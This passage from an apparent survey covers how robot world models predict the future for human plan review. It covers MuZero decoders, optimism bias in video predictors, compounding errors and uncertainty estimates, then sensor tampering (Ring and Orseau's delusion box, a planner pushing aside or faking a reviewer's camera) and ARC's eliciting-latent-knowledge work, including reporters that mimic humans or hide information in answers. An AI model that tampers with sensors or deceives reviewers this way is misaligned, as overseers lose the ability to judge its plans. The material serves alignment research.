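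Later robot systems often build on an encoder that others have already trained. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes how to scale up action predictors using data from many types of robot, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a predictor alongside a network that outputs actions. Both keep the visual encoder frozen, so if it discards information about some kind of object, training the later parts won't recover that information.

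### What researchers found inside MuZero

A value-equivalent model may discard a lot, but how much MuZero discards in practice has to be found by experiment. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. Two numbers, position and velocity, fully describe the state of this task, while the agents' latent states had four numbers. The researchers projected these latent states into three dimensions and plotted them.

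The agents had largely recovered the true state space, although nobody had trained them to. They had also distorted it, placing states with similar positions and velocities far apart when their values were very different. The recovery is encouraging, but both position and velocity affect how soon the car gets out of the valley, so a value-equivalent model has to keep them. MountainCar has no feature that such a model could leave out, as it could the vase.

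De Vries and colleagues also plotted the same drive in two ways, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region of the latent space. MuZero's loss doesn't prevent this as long as the predicted rewards, values and policies are accurate. A decoder trained only on encoded observations may therefore be unreliable on predicted states. Joint-embedding training directly penalizes the mismatch between predicted and encoded states.

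The researchers tried two extra loss terms, one that pulled predicted states toward encoded ones and one that trained a decoder. Neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but both sped up learning on MountainCar. In one run, an agent trained with the first term kept solving MountainCar while seeing the real state only once every 200 steps.

MuZero's model doesn't fully achieve value equivalence either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones in CartPole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even for the agent's usual behavior. They were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Without the learned policy that normally guides the search, planning with the model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.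 The policy seems to keep the search to action sequences the model predicts accurately. The prediction a reviewer sees for a rejected alternative may therefore be less accurate than the one for the chosen plan.

### Training MuZero with a decoder

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of what a decoder adds. The researchers trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, adding a reconstruction loss for the images decoded from both encoded and predicted states. For Atari, they also added a loss that aligned predicted states with encoded ones. Their networks were smaller than DeepMind's. The board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the version without a decoder set at 1,000.

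| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Playing strength changed little overall, and not in a consistent direction. The gain in Go probably means nothing, since the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 depending on the weights of the added losses.

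The decoded images varied more than the scores. In Go and Gomoku, the decoder put the stones in the right places for recent positions and stayed reliable for a small number of predicted steps, but its images were blurry by step 20. In Atari, the outlines were mostly right, but ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout could be missing even when the decoder worked from a real, current observation. Moving objects looked worse with prediction, and beyond five steps, the number MuZero predicts in training, the decoded Atari images clearly differed from the real ones.

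An agent that scores 359 points in Breakout has to return the ball many times, so its latent state almost certainly holds some information about where the ball is. The decoder did not draw the ball, even though the researchers trained it together with the model that produces the latent state and gave reconstruction 25 times the weight they used for board games. Someone reviewing these images would not see the object that matters most to the plan.

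Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions were clear, but impossible ones, such as a stone on an occupied point, were blurred. The tree included moves after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favored Black. Blur is a useful warning of an impossible position here because the decoder is accurate on ordinary positions. In the Atari games, blur would be hard to interpret because ordinary scenes are blurred too.

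### Decoders added for diagnosis

A decoder trained after the world model is finished can't change what the model has learned. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that improves a plan by running it repeatedly through a frozen LeWorldModel, whose latent states each have 192 numbers. For two of their four tasks, the researchers trained separate such decoders to turn these states back into images, but no action depends on the images.

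In TwoRooms, where an agent has to go through a doorway, the decoder reached 54.8 decibels on held-out episodes. Scores based on squared error can be high even when a small object is missing, but that is unlikely at this level, because one pixel wrong by the full brightness range in a 224 by 224 frame would alone lower the score to 47 decibels. However, the scene is very simple, with an agent moving among fixed walls.

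The decoder for PushT, the block-pushing task, was much weaker. Its squared error on new frames was only 3.7 times lower than that of always showing the average image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the remaining error is large enough to hide a full-contrast object about eight pixels square. Bansal and colleagues use the decoded pictures to locate the block and the pusher, and warn against treating blur as evidence about the world model.

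To find the source of an error, they compare three rows of images: the actual frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded predictions. They attribute any difference between the first two rows entirely to the decoder, but the encoder may have dropped the detail. A probe, a small classifier that reads one fact from the latent state, could help distinguish these cases.

This comparison exposed a mistake in TwoRooms. The prediction looked right for the first block of actions, but then the imagined agent stalled against the dividing wall while the real one passed through the doorway. The encoded and decoded frames matched the real ones throughout, so the decoder did not cause the error. The episode still succeeded, ending 15.5 pixels from the target, within the 16-pixel tolerance. A reviewer would have seen a failing plan and might well have rejected it.

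### What a decoder restores, and its price

Training a decoder jointly with the world model is better for oversight than adding one later, because only joint training can keep visible facts that the reward ignores, such as the vase, in the latent state. If the encoder is frozen, joint training would have to include retraining it. The recordings also have to include some falling vases, or the model will have little basis for predicting that a vase will fall.

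Performance seems to drop only slightly in the games that Guei and colleagues tested, but joint training was awkward. In Breakout, a reconstruction weight of 15 or less gave mostly incorrect pictures, and large weights caused occasional spikes in the decoder's loss that damaged both play and pictures. They settled on 25 and limited the size of each training update. A camera image of a cluttered house contains far more irrelevant detail, so the competition for capacity could be worse there.

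A planner can search in latent space and still show a preview of the plan it chooses. A standard search with LeWorldModel predicts 45,000 latent states to choose one plan of five action blocks. The preview needs only five images, one for each block of the chosen plan, so the slowness of planning in pixels is a weak argument against it.

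## Whether the predicted future matches what happens

Even if a decoder draws the planner's prediction accurately, the prediction may be wrong. Researchers can measure this error by giving a model the actions a robot carried out and comparing the model's video with the recording of the robot.

### Replaying real actions

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for seven models that predict video from low-level actions. Its recordings show human hands and two robots, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring colored water and opening drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40 percent of which fail. Each model receives the first image and the full list of actions but no later real images, so it has to continue from its own output.

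The researchers scored each prediction from 0 to 100 in four ways:

- **Physical state correctness** measures whether each attempt ends the right way. GPT-5.5 wrote statements about the last real frame of an attempt, such as "The banana is on the table", and then judged whether the predicted frame satisfied them.
- **Interaction spatial alignment** measures how close the arms, hands and objects stay to their real positions.
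- **Key interaction area fidelity** compares the appearance of those regions only, so an accurate background earns nothing.
- **Multi-view action coherence** checks the arm's position from three cameras, for models that produce all three views.

When 119 people compared pairs of predictions with the real recording, their preferences agreed with the scores 88 to 93 percent of the time. These are the results for the AgiBot under human control, with the score for the first 30 seconds followed by the score for the whole episode:

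| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Key area fidelity | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56 → 42 | 54 → 38 | 38 → 25 | – |
| Ctrl-World | 51 → 38 | 57 → 29 | 41 → 23 | 66 → 39 |
| DreamDojo | 53 → 38 | 54 → 18 | 44 → 25 | – |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 → 33 | 67 → 25 | 41 → 21 | – |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 → 60 | 81 → 73 | 68 → 56 | 98 → 97 |

The physical score may overstate how well the models perform. GPT-5.5 wrote a statement for every fruit whose position was clear, so a model can score points for fruit that the robot never touched.

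The next table averages the first three scores for the other recordings. The second column covers episodes in which a trained policy controlled the AgiBot, which were short enough to need only one score.

| Model | AgiBot, policy control | YAM | Human hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49 | 52 → 41 | – |
| Ctrl-World | 34 | 49 → 26 | – |
| DreamDojo | 45 | 54 → 32 | – |
| Cosmos 3 | 43 | 59 → 38 | 34 → 17 |
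| GE-Sim 2.0 | 65 | 66 → 51 | – |
| JointControlVideo | – | – | 44 → 29 |
| OSCAR | – | – | 43 → 28 |

The columns do not fairly compare robots against hands, because only the AgiBot had training recordings made for this test, and the models were not adapted for the hands.

All the models placed the arm or hand more accurately than the objects. In the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm alignment and 29.1 for object alignment, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The commands given to the model largely determine where the arm goes, while an object's motion depends on contact. In one example, the predicted arm stayed close to its real path, but the model showed a drawer still open when the robot had closed it. A preview of the household robot's route past the bookshelf could also show the elbow accurately but misplace the vase, and the accurate arm would make the video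 more convincing.

The average score for GE-Sim 2.0 fell from 86 over the first 10 seconds to 63 over 120 seconds, and the other four models ended between 27 and 35. Cosmos 3 was the best of those four up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds, so the model that scores best in a short test may not be the best one for long previews.

In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit. The model's video showed a successful grasp.

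### Failures that look like successes

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the term "optimism bias" for a model predicting success for actions that should fail. They trace it to training data, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, with failures often filtered out or never recorded.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that a model can ignore actions without increasing its training loss if every situation x in the training data comes with only one action, a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), define h(x) = f(x, π(x)). On every training example, h makes the same prediction as f, so it has the same loss without using the action. For example, if every recorded gripper closes in the right place and lifts the cup, a model can learn that cups rise whenever grippers close. The proof shows only that training permits this.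 A real network may still learn something about missed grasps from related situations.

Yang and colleagues describe the prediction as a product of two factors, one for what usually follows from a scene and one for what the action implies. Suppose the scene favors success by 19 to 1 and the action favors failure by 5 to 1. The combined odds of success are 19 to 5, so the model still gives success a 79 percent probability.

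The test for this bias used successful actions changed in six ways that should cause failure, such as loosening the grip or letting go too early. The smaller version of DreamDojo predicted the failure in 48.7 percent of cases. After further training on successful demonstrations by one type of robot, its predictions showed 92 percent of ordinary tasks being completed, up from 14 percent, but it predicted only 23.1 percent of the failures. Some of its earlier accuracy on failures may have come from being unable to depict success. The larger version did worse, predicting 12.8 percent of the failures both before and after that training.

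Xu and colleagues tested for the bias on a physical arm that moved a cup. They adapted Ctrl-World to the scene using successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed when the arm carried them out. In 65 cases, the predicted images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure somewhat overstates the bias. On a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as successes, while people who didn't know which model had made each prediction counted 8.

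Showing a failing plan as a success is the worst kind of error for a reviewer, because it removes the evidence that would justify a rejection. Suppose 10 plans in 100 would fail, and the model shows 8 of those as successes. A reviewer who rejects every visible failure stops only two plans, and 8 of the 98 approved plans fail, so review lowers the failure rate from 10 percent to about 8. If the model instead showed all 10 failures correctly but also showed 8 good plans as failures, the reviewer would reject those eight good plans but approve no bad ones. A false success also looks normal, unlike a ball that vanishes in midair, and it inflates the score the planner gives the plan.

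Training on failures helps a model predict them. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions from some point onward, and recorded what happened when they carried out the altered versions. The training data then included different actions that led to different outcomes from the same start. After this training, people judged none of the 15 predicted failures to be successes. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80 to 30 percent, but the share of successes it rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent.

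A model can also seem to have stopped overpredicting success because it now predicts failure for almost every plan. On another set of simulated tasks, the model rated only 2.5 percent of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99 percent of successes as failures. A developer therefore has to test a preview on plans that work as well as on plans that don't.

About a fifth of the attempts in the WorldOracle training recordings for the AgiBot were failed or suboptimal, and the models still got many outcomes wrong. Side effects are harder to cover in training data than missed grasps. To apply Xu and colleagues' method to the bookshelf, someone would first have to think of the possibility that the robot might knock over vases, then let it do so or simulate it.

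### How errors build up

A world model uses each prediction as input for the next, so mistakes carry forward. If each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a rollout of n steps is entirely right with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 90 percent for 5 steps and 36 percent for 50.

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because a model's mistakes tend to occur together. Once a model wrongly predicts that the gripper is holding the fruit, the following steps are wrong too. In the extreme case, a model gets every step right in 98 out of 100 rollouts and every step wrong in the other two. Its accuracy per step and its chance of getting a whole 50-step rollout right are then both 98 percent. A reviewer also doesn't need every detail to be right, and can still use a rollout that gets a curtain wrong if it gets the vase right.

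Errors also have sizes, which later steps can increase or reduce. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error already present by at most L. After H steps the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. With ε = 1 millimeter and H = 50, the limit is more than a meter if L = 1.1 and less than a centimeter if L = 0.9. A vase about to tip is like the case where L = 1.1, while a ball rolling into a bowl is like the case where L = 0.9, since it settles at the bottom even if the model has its starting point slightly wrong. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the dynamics of the system affected the size and growth of long-range errors more than the choice of data or model did. A preview length that works for one task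 may therefore be far too long for another.

### Planning from imagination alone

How far ahead a prediction remains useful also depends on how the planner uses it. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* on simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. They trained a predictor on top of the frozen visual encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to Meta's V-JEPA 2.

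At points in an expert's demonstration, researchers compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random action sequences. The model predicted the outcome of each five-step sequence and scored it by how close the predicted latent states came to a target frame later in the demonstration. They called the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10 percent of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. V-JEPA 2.1 met this standard for targets up to 10 steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions, but its ranking was reliable only up to the same distance.

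Prediction error was not the main cause. Even with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, in place of the model, success fell from 92 to 41 percent as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. A five-step rollout can't reach a target 20 steps away, and the states it reaches may all look about equally far from the target. Extending the rollout to the target made the rankings reliable for targets up to at least 20 steps away.

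Random alternatives are an easy test, though. The ranking was no longer reliable when the researchers used 30-step rollouts and made the alternatives by changing the expert's actions only slightly. A reviewer often cares about differences this small, such as whether the robot's elbow passes a few centimeters closer to the shelf.

They also had the model plan whole tasks towards an image of the finished result. In pure imagination, it received only the first real observation and then planned from its own predicted states. With feedback, it received a new observation after every step.

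| Rollout length | Pure imagination | New observation after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Giving the planner feedback and nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised its success rate with five-step rollouts to 76 percent. Someone who reviews a complete task before it starts, like the planner in pure imagination, sees only the model's predictions after the first frame. The percentages don't directly measure how accurate such a preview is, because they also depend on how well the planner chooses actions.

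### Previews that go out of date

Replanning after each step replaces the predicted state with a new observation, so the agent doesn't act on 50 steps of accumulated error. But the preview that the reviewer approved still shows the future predicted from the first observation. If the robot's wheel slips on the third step around the sofa, the robot may compute a new route from its actual position, while the approved video continues from the predicted one.

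The preview can also be wrong from the start if the machine carries out plans differently from the machine in the training data. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) describes this problem in vehicles, where the same planned trajectory can produce different motion under different controllers.

A robot can detect when a prediction has stopped matching events. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model that predicts a sequence of actions and the resulting video. As the robot acts, a small network compares each new camera image with that video, the remaining actions and the instruction. The network estimates the probability that the remaining actions will still work, and the robot replans if this falls below 0.5. On 50 simulated tasks with randomized scenes, the system succeeded 88.2 percent of the time and made 1.7 plans per task. A similar system that replanned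 after every 16 actions succeeded 85.7 percent of the time and made 5.5 plans per task.

Two plans would be easier for a person to review than six, and the same check could determine when the robot asks for approval again. But Wang and colleagues trained the network to estimate whether the task would succeed, so it wouldn't stop the robot if a vase fell without blocking its path. A check for reviewers would need to be trained on the differences they care about.

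### What an uncertainty estimate adds

A preview can also include an estimate of the model's reliability. The usual method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. This can distinguish between cases that have the same average prediction. If five models each give the rug route a 40 percent chance of a spill, they all predict that the outcome depends on chance. If two predict a certain spill and three predict none, the average is also 40 percent, but at least two of the models are wrong, and more data might resolve the disagreement.

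*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested how well disagreement identifies bad predictions. It did fairly well one step ahead in familiar situations, where the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.56. By step 15 the correlation had fallen to 0.22. When predictions from all steps were pooled, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors just as well as disagreement did. Late in a rollout, disagreement may therefore tell a reviewer little more than that distant predictions are less reliable.

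Agreement among the models in an ensemble is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble whose five members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When five separate models were trained instead, the spread of their predictions matched the actual error better, although those models also had more parameters in total. Comparing separate models still can't reveal a mistake that they all make. For example, if all five were trained only on successful grasps, they may all predict that the gripper has caught the fruit when it has missed.

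Ensembles also take too much compute for most large video models. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead train a small added network to estimate, for each part of a predicted latent video, the probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. One version minimizes (q − y)², where y is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. As with the faint puddle, the average minimizes the expected squared error, but here the average is a calibrated probability. If a kind of prediction is accurate 70 percent of the time, the expected loss is lowest at q = 0.7.

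Mei and colleagues turn these probabilities into a heatmap in which red marks the least reliable areas. A reviewer who sees red around the vase could ask for another route or a closer look before the robot moves. The heatmap is therefore more useful than one confidence score for the whole video. But the network learns from the errors in its training recordings. If those recordings contain hardly any falling vases, it has little basis for marking the vase red, and an unmarked vase shouldn't reassure the reviewer much.

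## Tampered cameras and the gap between predicted observations and predicted states

Better predictions would help with a model that wrongly predicts a successful grasp, but not when the plan interferes with a camera. A model that has learned how covering or turning a camera changes the image can predict the resulting video correctly, and the reviewer who watches it will still misjudge the state of the room.

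### Scoring the image or the room

Suppose the household robot's designers finally think of the vase. They mount a camera opposite the bookshelf and deduct 10 points if its image shows a broken vase. On its way to the shelf the robot can push this camera aside, which takes one extra step. A planner could compute the deduction from the predicted observation, meaning the camera's image, or from the predicted state of the room:

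| Plan | Score using the predicted image | Score using the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| Past the bookshelf, 5 steps; the vase falls | 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 | 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 |
| Around the sofa, 8 steps | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Push the camera aside, then past the bookshelf, 6 steps; the vase falls | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 6 − 10 = 4 |

The first score selects the plan that moves the camera, and the second selects the sofa plan. The world model's predictions are correct in both cases. A reviewer watching the predicted feed would see the view swing toward a wall, but would notice nothing if the plan instead put a photograph of the intact shelf in front of the lens between two frames.

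Computing the score from the latent state does not by itself solve the problem of tampered cameras. Dreamer's reward network takes the latent state as input, but it learns to predict the rewards the agent received. If those rewards came from software that checks a camera image, an accurate reward network predicts the software's output, even when the camera has been tampered with.

### The delusion box

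In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modeled sensor tampering with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world, so the agent can choose what it will observe.

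They then asked which of four idealized agents would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, at most 1, as part of the observation. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the reward it expects from not using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

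An agent whose goal depends on its observations also uses the box, as does one that tries to predict its observations correctly. The exception is an ideal knowledge-seeking agent, because it would learn less from faked observations than from the world. Ring and Orseau also point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it may have an accurate picture of the world while its score is false.

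As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) to define the agent's utility in terms of the environment model it learns rather than what it observes. The agent learns this model from its actions as well as its observations, so the history it learns from includes covering the lens. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the argument by dividing each state into an inner state and a delusion that alters the reported reward. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by changing the delusion.

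Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the remedy needs an accurate model, but he thinks that agents without one will have simpler and more serious problems. As an example, he imagines shooting himself while trying to dry his hair because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent on a grid that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

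Their version of Hibbard's remedy computes the reward from the agent's belief state, a summary of everything it has observed and done. The reward function has to interpret that summary correctly, which is difficult because the encoding can differ between models. The vector (0.9, 0.1) could mean 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area in one model and 10 percent in another, so retraining the world model could reverse what the agent is rewarded for.

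The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations favors tracking the real diamonds only if some later observation might reveal them. In the grid example, a later observation can reveal them, because trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to leave it alone, because it needs the images to act. It has no such reason to spare a separate camera, such as one installed only for reviewers. The household robot, for example, can cross the room without the camera opposite the bookshelf.

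### The SmartVault

The agents in this early work maximize a reward signal, and no person looks at their plans. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, put a human judge into the problem. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Their SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Nobody can work all the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner has an AI system do it:

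1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good.
3. The developers train another model to predict these judgments, so a person doesn't have to watch every candidate.
4. A search procedure tries many action sequences, and the system carries out the one with the best predicted judgment.

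People can follow some of the action sequences directly, but others are far too complicated, so for those they depend on the predicted video. One such plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or let a thief take it and put a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. If people approve the plan and the system carries it out exactly, the camera will record what the preview showed, even though the real diamond is gone.

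Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, but they don't want to rely on them. A more capable system may fool sensors that a weaker one couldn't, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They treat a person sent to look at the diamond as one more sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

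How much extra cameras help depends on how much harder each one makes tampering. If the household robot needs one step to disable each camera, a plan that disables n of them scores 15 − n, so four cameras are enough to bring it below the sofa's 12. Extra cameras don't help against a plan that alters the software that all the feeds pass through, because that plan is no harder with forty cameras than with four. The argument against relying on cameras is therefore weak for a machine with an arm and a short list of possible movements, but strong for a system that can find plans its owners would never think of.

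### Asking the predictor directly

Christiano and colleagues' remedy starts from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the thief's screen rips an hour after the theft. A predictor that correctly shows the rip and the empty pedestal behind it must have represented the screen somewhere in its computation, even though its video of the first hour doesn't reveal the screen.

They picture the predictor as two stages. The first infers what is happening, and the second turns the result into video. These correspond to Dreamer's latent state and decoder. They propose adding a reporter, a second output network that reads the same internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no while the video shows a diamond, the reviewer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. They call the general problem eliciting latent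 knowledge, or ELK.

The reporter is difficult to train because it needs questions with correct answers, and people can supply those answers only for situations they understand. The first proposal is to let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are obvious, so people can label every case with confidence. The developers train the reporter on these cases and hope that it keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

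### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables that specifies how the probability of each variable depends on others. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

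A direct translator computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. For example, it could search the points in space for the one that contains a diamond, then check whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's variables and uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v̂ the predicted video and a the actions. Let T be the translation and H the inference a person would make. The two reporters answer a question q like this:

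- Direct translator: answer(q, T(z))
- Human simulator: answer(q, H(v̂, a))

The training set contains only cases in which people can tell what happened, so both formulas give the same answers throughout. They differ only in the cases that the reporter is there to catch:

| Is the diamond in the vault? | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
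| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief covers the lens clumsily | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief fakes the video perfectly | None | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on every training example, so their losses are equal and the training data don't favor either one. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, which is the wrong one. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 10 mistakes and has no training errors, while a perfect direct translator has 10. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside because the problem remains even if every label is right.

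If training produces the human simulator, the reporter gives people no information beyond what they could infer from the video. A search that uses its answers will again favor any plan that fools people.

### Three fixes and how each could fail

Christiano and colleagues examine proposals by playing a game. A "builder" suggests a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a bad reporter.

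One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers consider only numbers 12, 90 and 17 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates those observers gives a wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

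The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels and fails only later, when the AI uses something no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt memory through transistor physics. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may uncover useful facts more easily than anyone can explain them.

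Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator's answer also depends on whether any evidence of the theft will reach the camera later, so the simulator must read variables that the predictor computes near the end.

A thief might first tamper with the camera so well that no evidence of a theft can ever appear, and only then decide whether to steal. At the moment of tampering, the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can tell what people will believe finishes before the direct translator does, so the penalty favors it.

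The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, divided into 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. One group of proposals started from pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both worlds, while a direct translator distinguishes them, so these proposals would reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

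The counterexample is a reporter that randomizes. It computes what a person would believe, for instance that the diamond is 90 percent likely to be safe. It then uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick "safe" nine times out of ten and "stolen" otherwise. On the training cases people are certain, so the random choice makes no difference and the answers stay correct. On uncertain cases the answers vary with the internal state, as the proposal requires, but the variation is unrelated to what happened to the diamond. Among 100 such cases with 10 real thefts, this reporter would report about 10 thefts, of which about one would be real.

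Several entrants tried to reward only useful variation. They would train a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when the second AI succeeds. A reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. If the developers strip out the wording, it could still hide information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, like what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to the versions that only more elaborate codes of this kind could defeat, because it isn't clear that a reporter could produce such codes with little computation.

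### Would training find the direct translator anyway?

These counterexamples show that a bad reporter is possible, but a developer with a particular robot cares whether training would produce one, and none of them shows that it would. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones correctly. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so reading off the answer may be the simplest thing to learn, whereas a human simulator needs a model of how people reason.

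They answer that the comparison can change as predictors grow. The difficulty of simulating a person depends on the person and stays about the same, but translation can get harder with the predictor, with no obvious limit. If the predictor represents the room as molecules or atoms, finding the diamond may take a more complicated function than guessing what a viewer would think.

This seems to favor the direct translator in small systems like the household robot, but only when the alternative is a reporter that simulates a person. The robot's reporter could get the same training loss by checking whether the predicted image contains an upright vase. That shortcut requires no theory of human reasoning, and it may be easier to learn than the vase's actual position. Researchers can tamper with sensors on purpose to test which of the two a network learns.

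Another objection is that the predictor may represent the world in terms that don't correspond to diamonds or vaults, leaving nothing to translate. Christiano and colleagues share this worry, which they call ontology mismatch. They are less concerned about a model that represents the world as atoms than about one whose concepts are so messy that people have no words for them. To keep the problem manageable, they ask for correct answers only in clear cases. For example, a reporter has to answer correctly if the diamond has been swapped for a fake, but it doesn't have to settle whether a diamond whose carbon atoms were replaced one by one over many years is still the same diamond.

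They also offer informal criteria for when a model has the relevant knowledge. Some feature of its computation should track the fact, and this should improve the model's predictions. By this standard, a video predictor may have less knowledge than the SmartVault story suggests. Suppose a thief makes the camera play a recorded loop forever. The predictor has to represent the loop to get the video right, but it doesn't have to represent where the diamond went, because that affects no future frame. Everitt and colleagues reached the same condition for belief states.

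A reporter could then answer "Is the camera showing the room?" but not "Where is the diamond?" The first answer would usually be enough, since a reviewer can reject any plan that leaves the camera showing something else. A perfect fake diamond on the pedestal is harder to catch, because the camera does show the room. The predictor may have to represent the swap to predict what the camera shows in the seconds around it, but may later stop representing it if nothing ever exposes the fake.

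One can also avoid the problem by not planning this way. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that choosing actions directly from predicted observations would probably require access to the predictor's latent knowledge. They look for other uses of a predictor, such as asking what a researcher will have written after a year of work. The user can stipulate what the cameras show but not what is true behind them, and so has to choose observations that are hard to explain unless the desired facts hold. This is an alternative to a planner with an approval button and doesn't make one safer.

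### What ARC has published since 2021

In December 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

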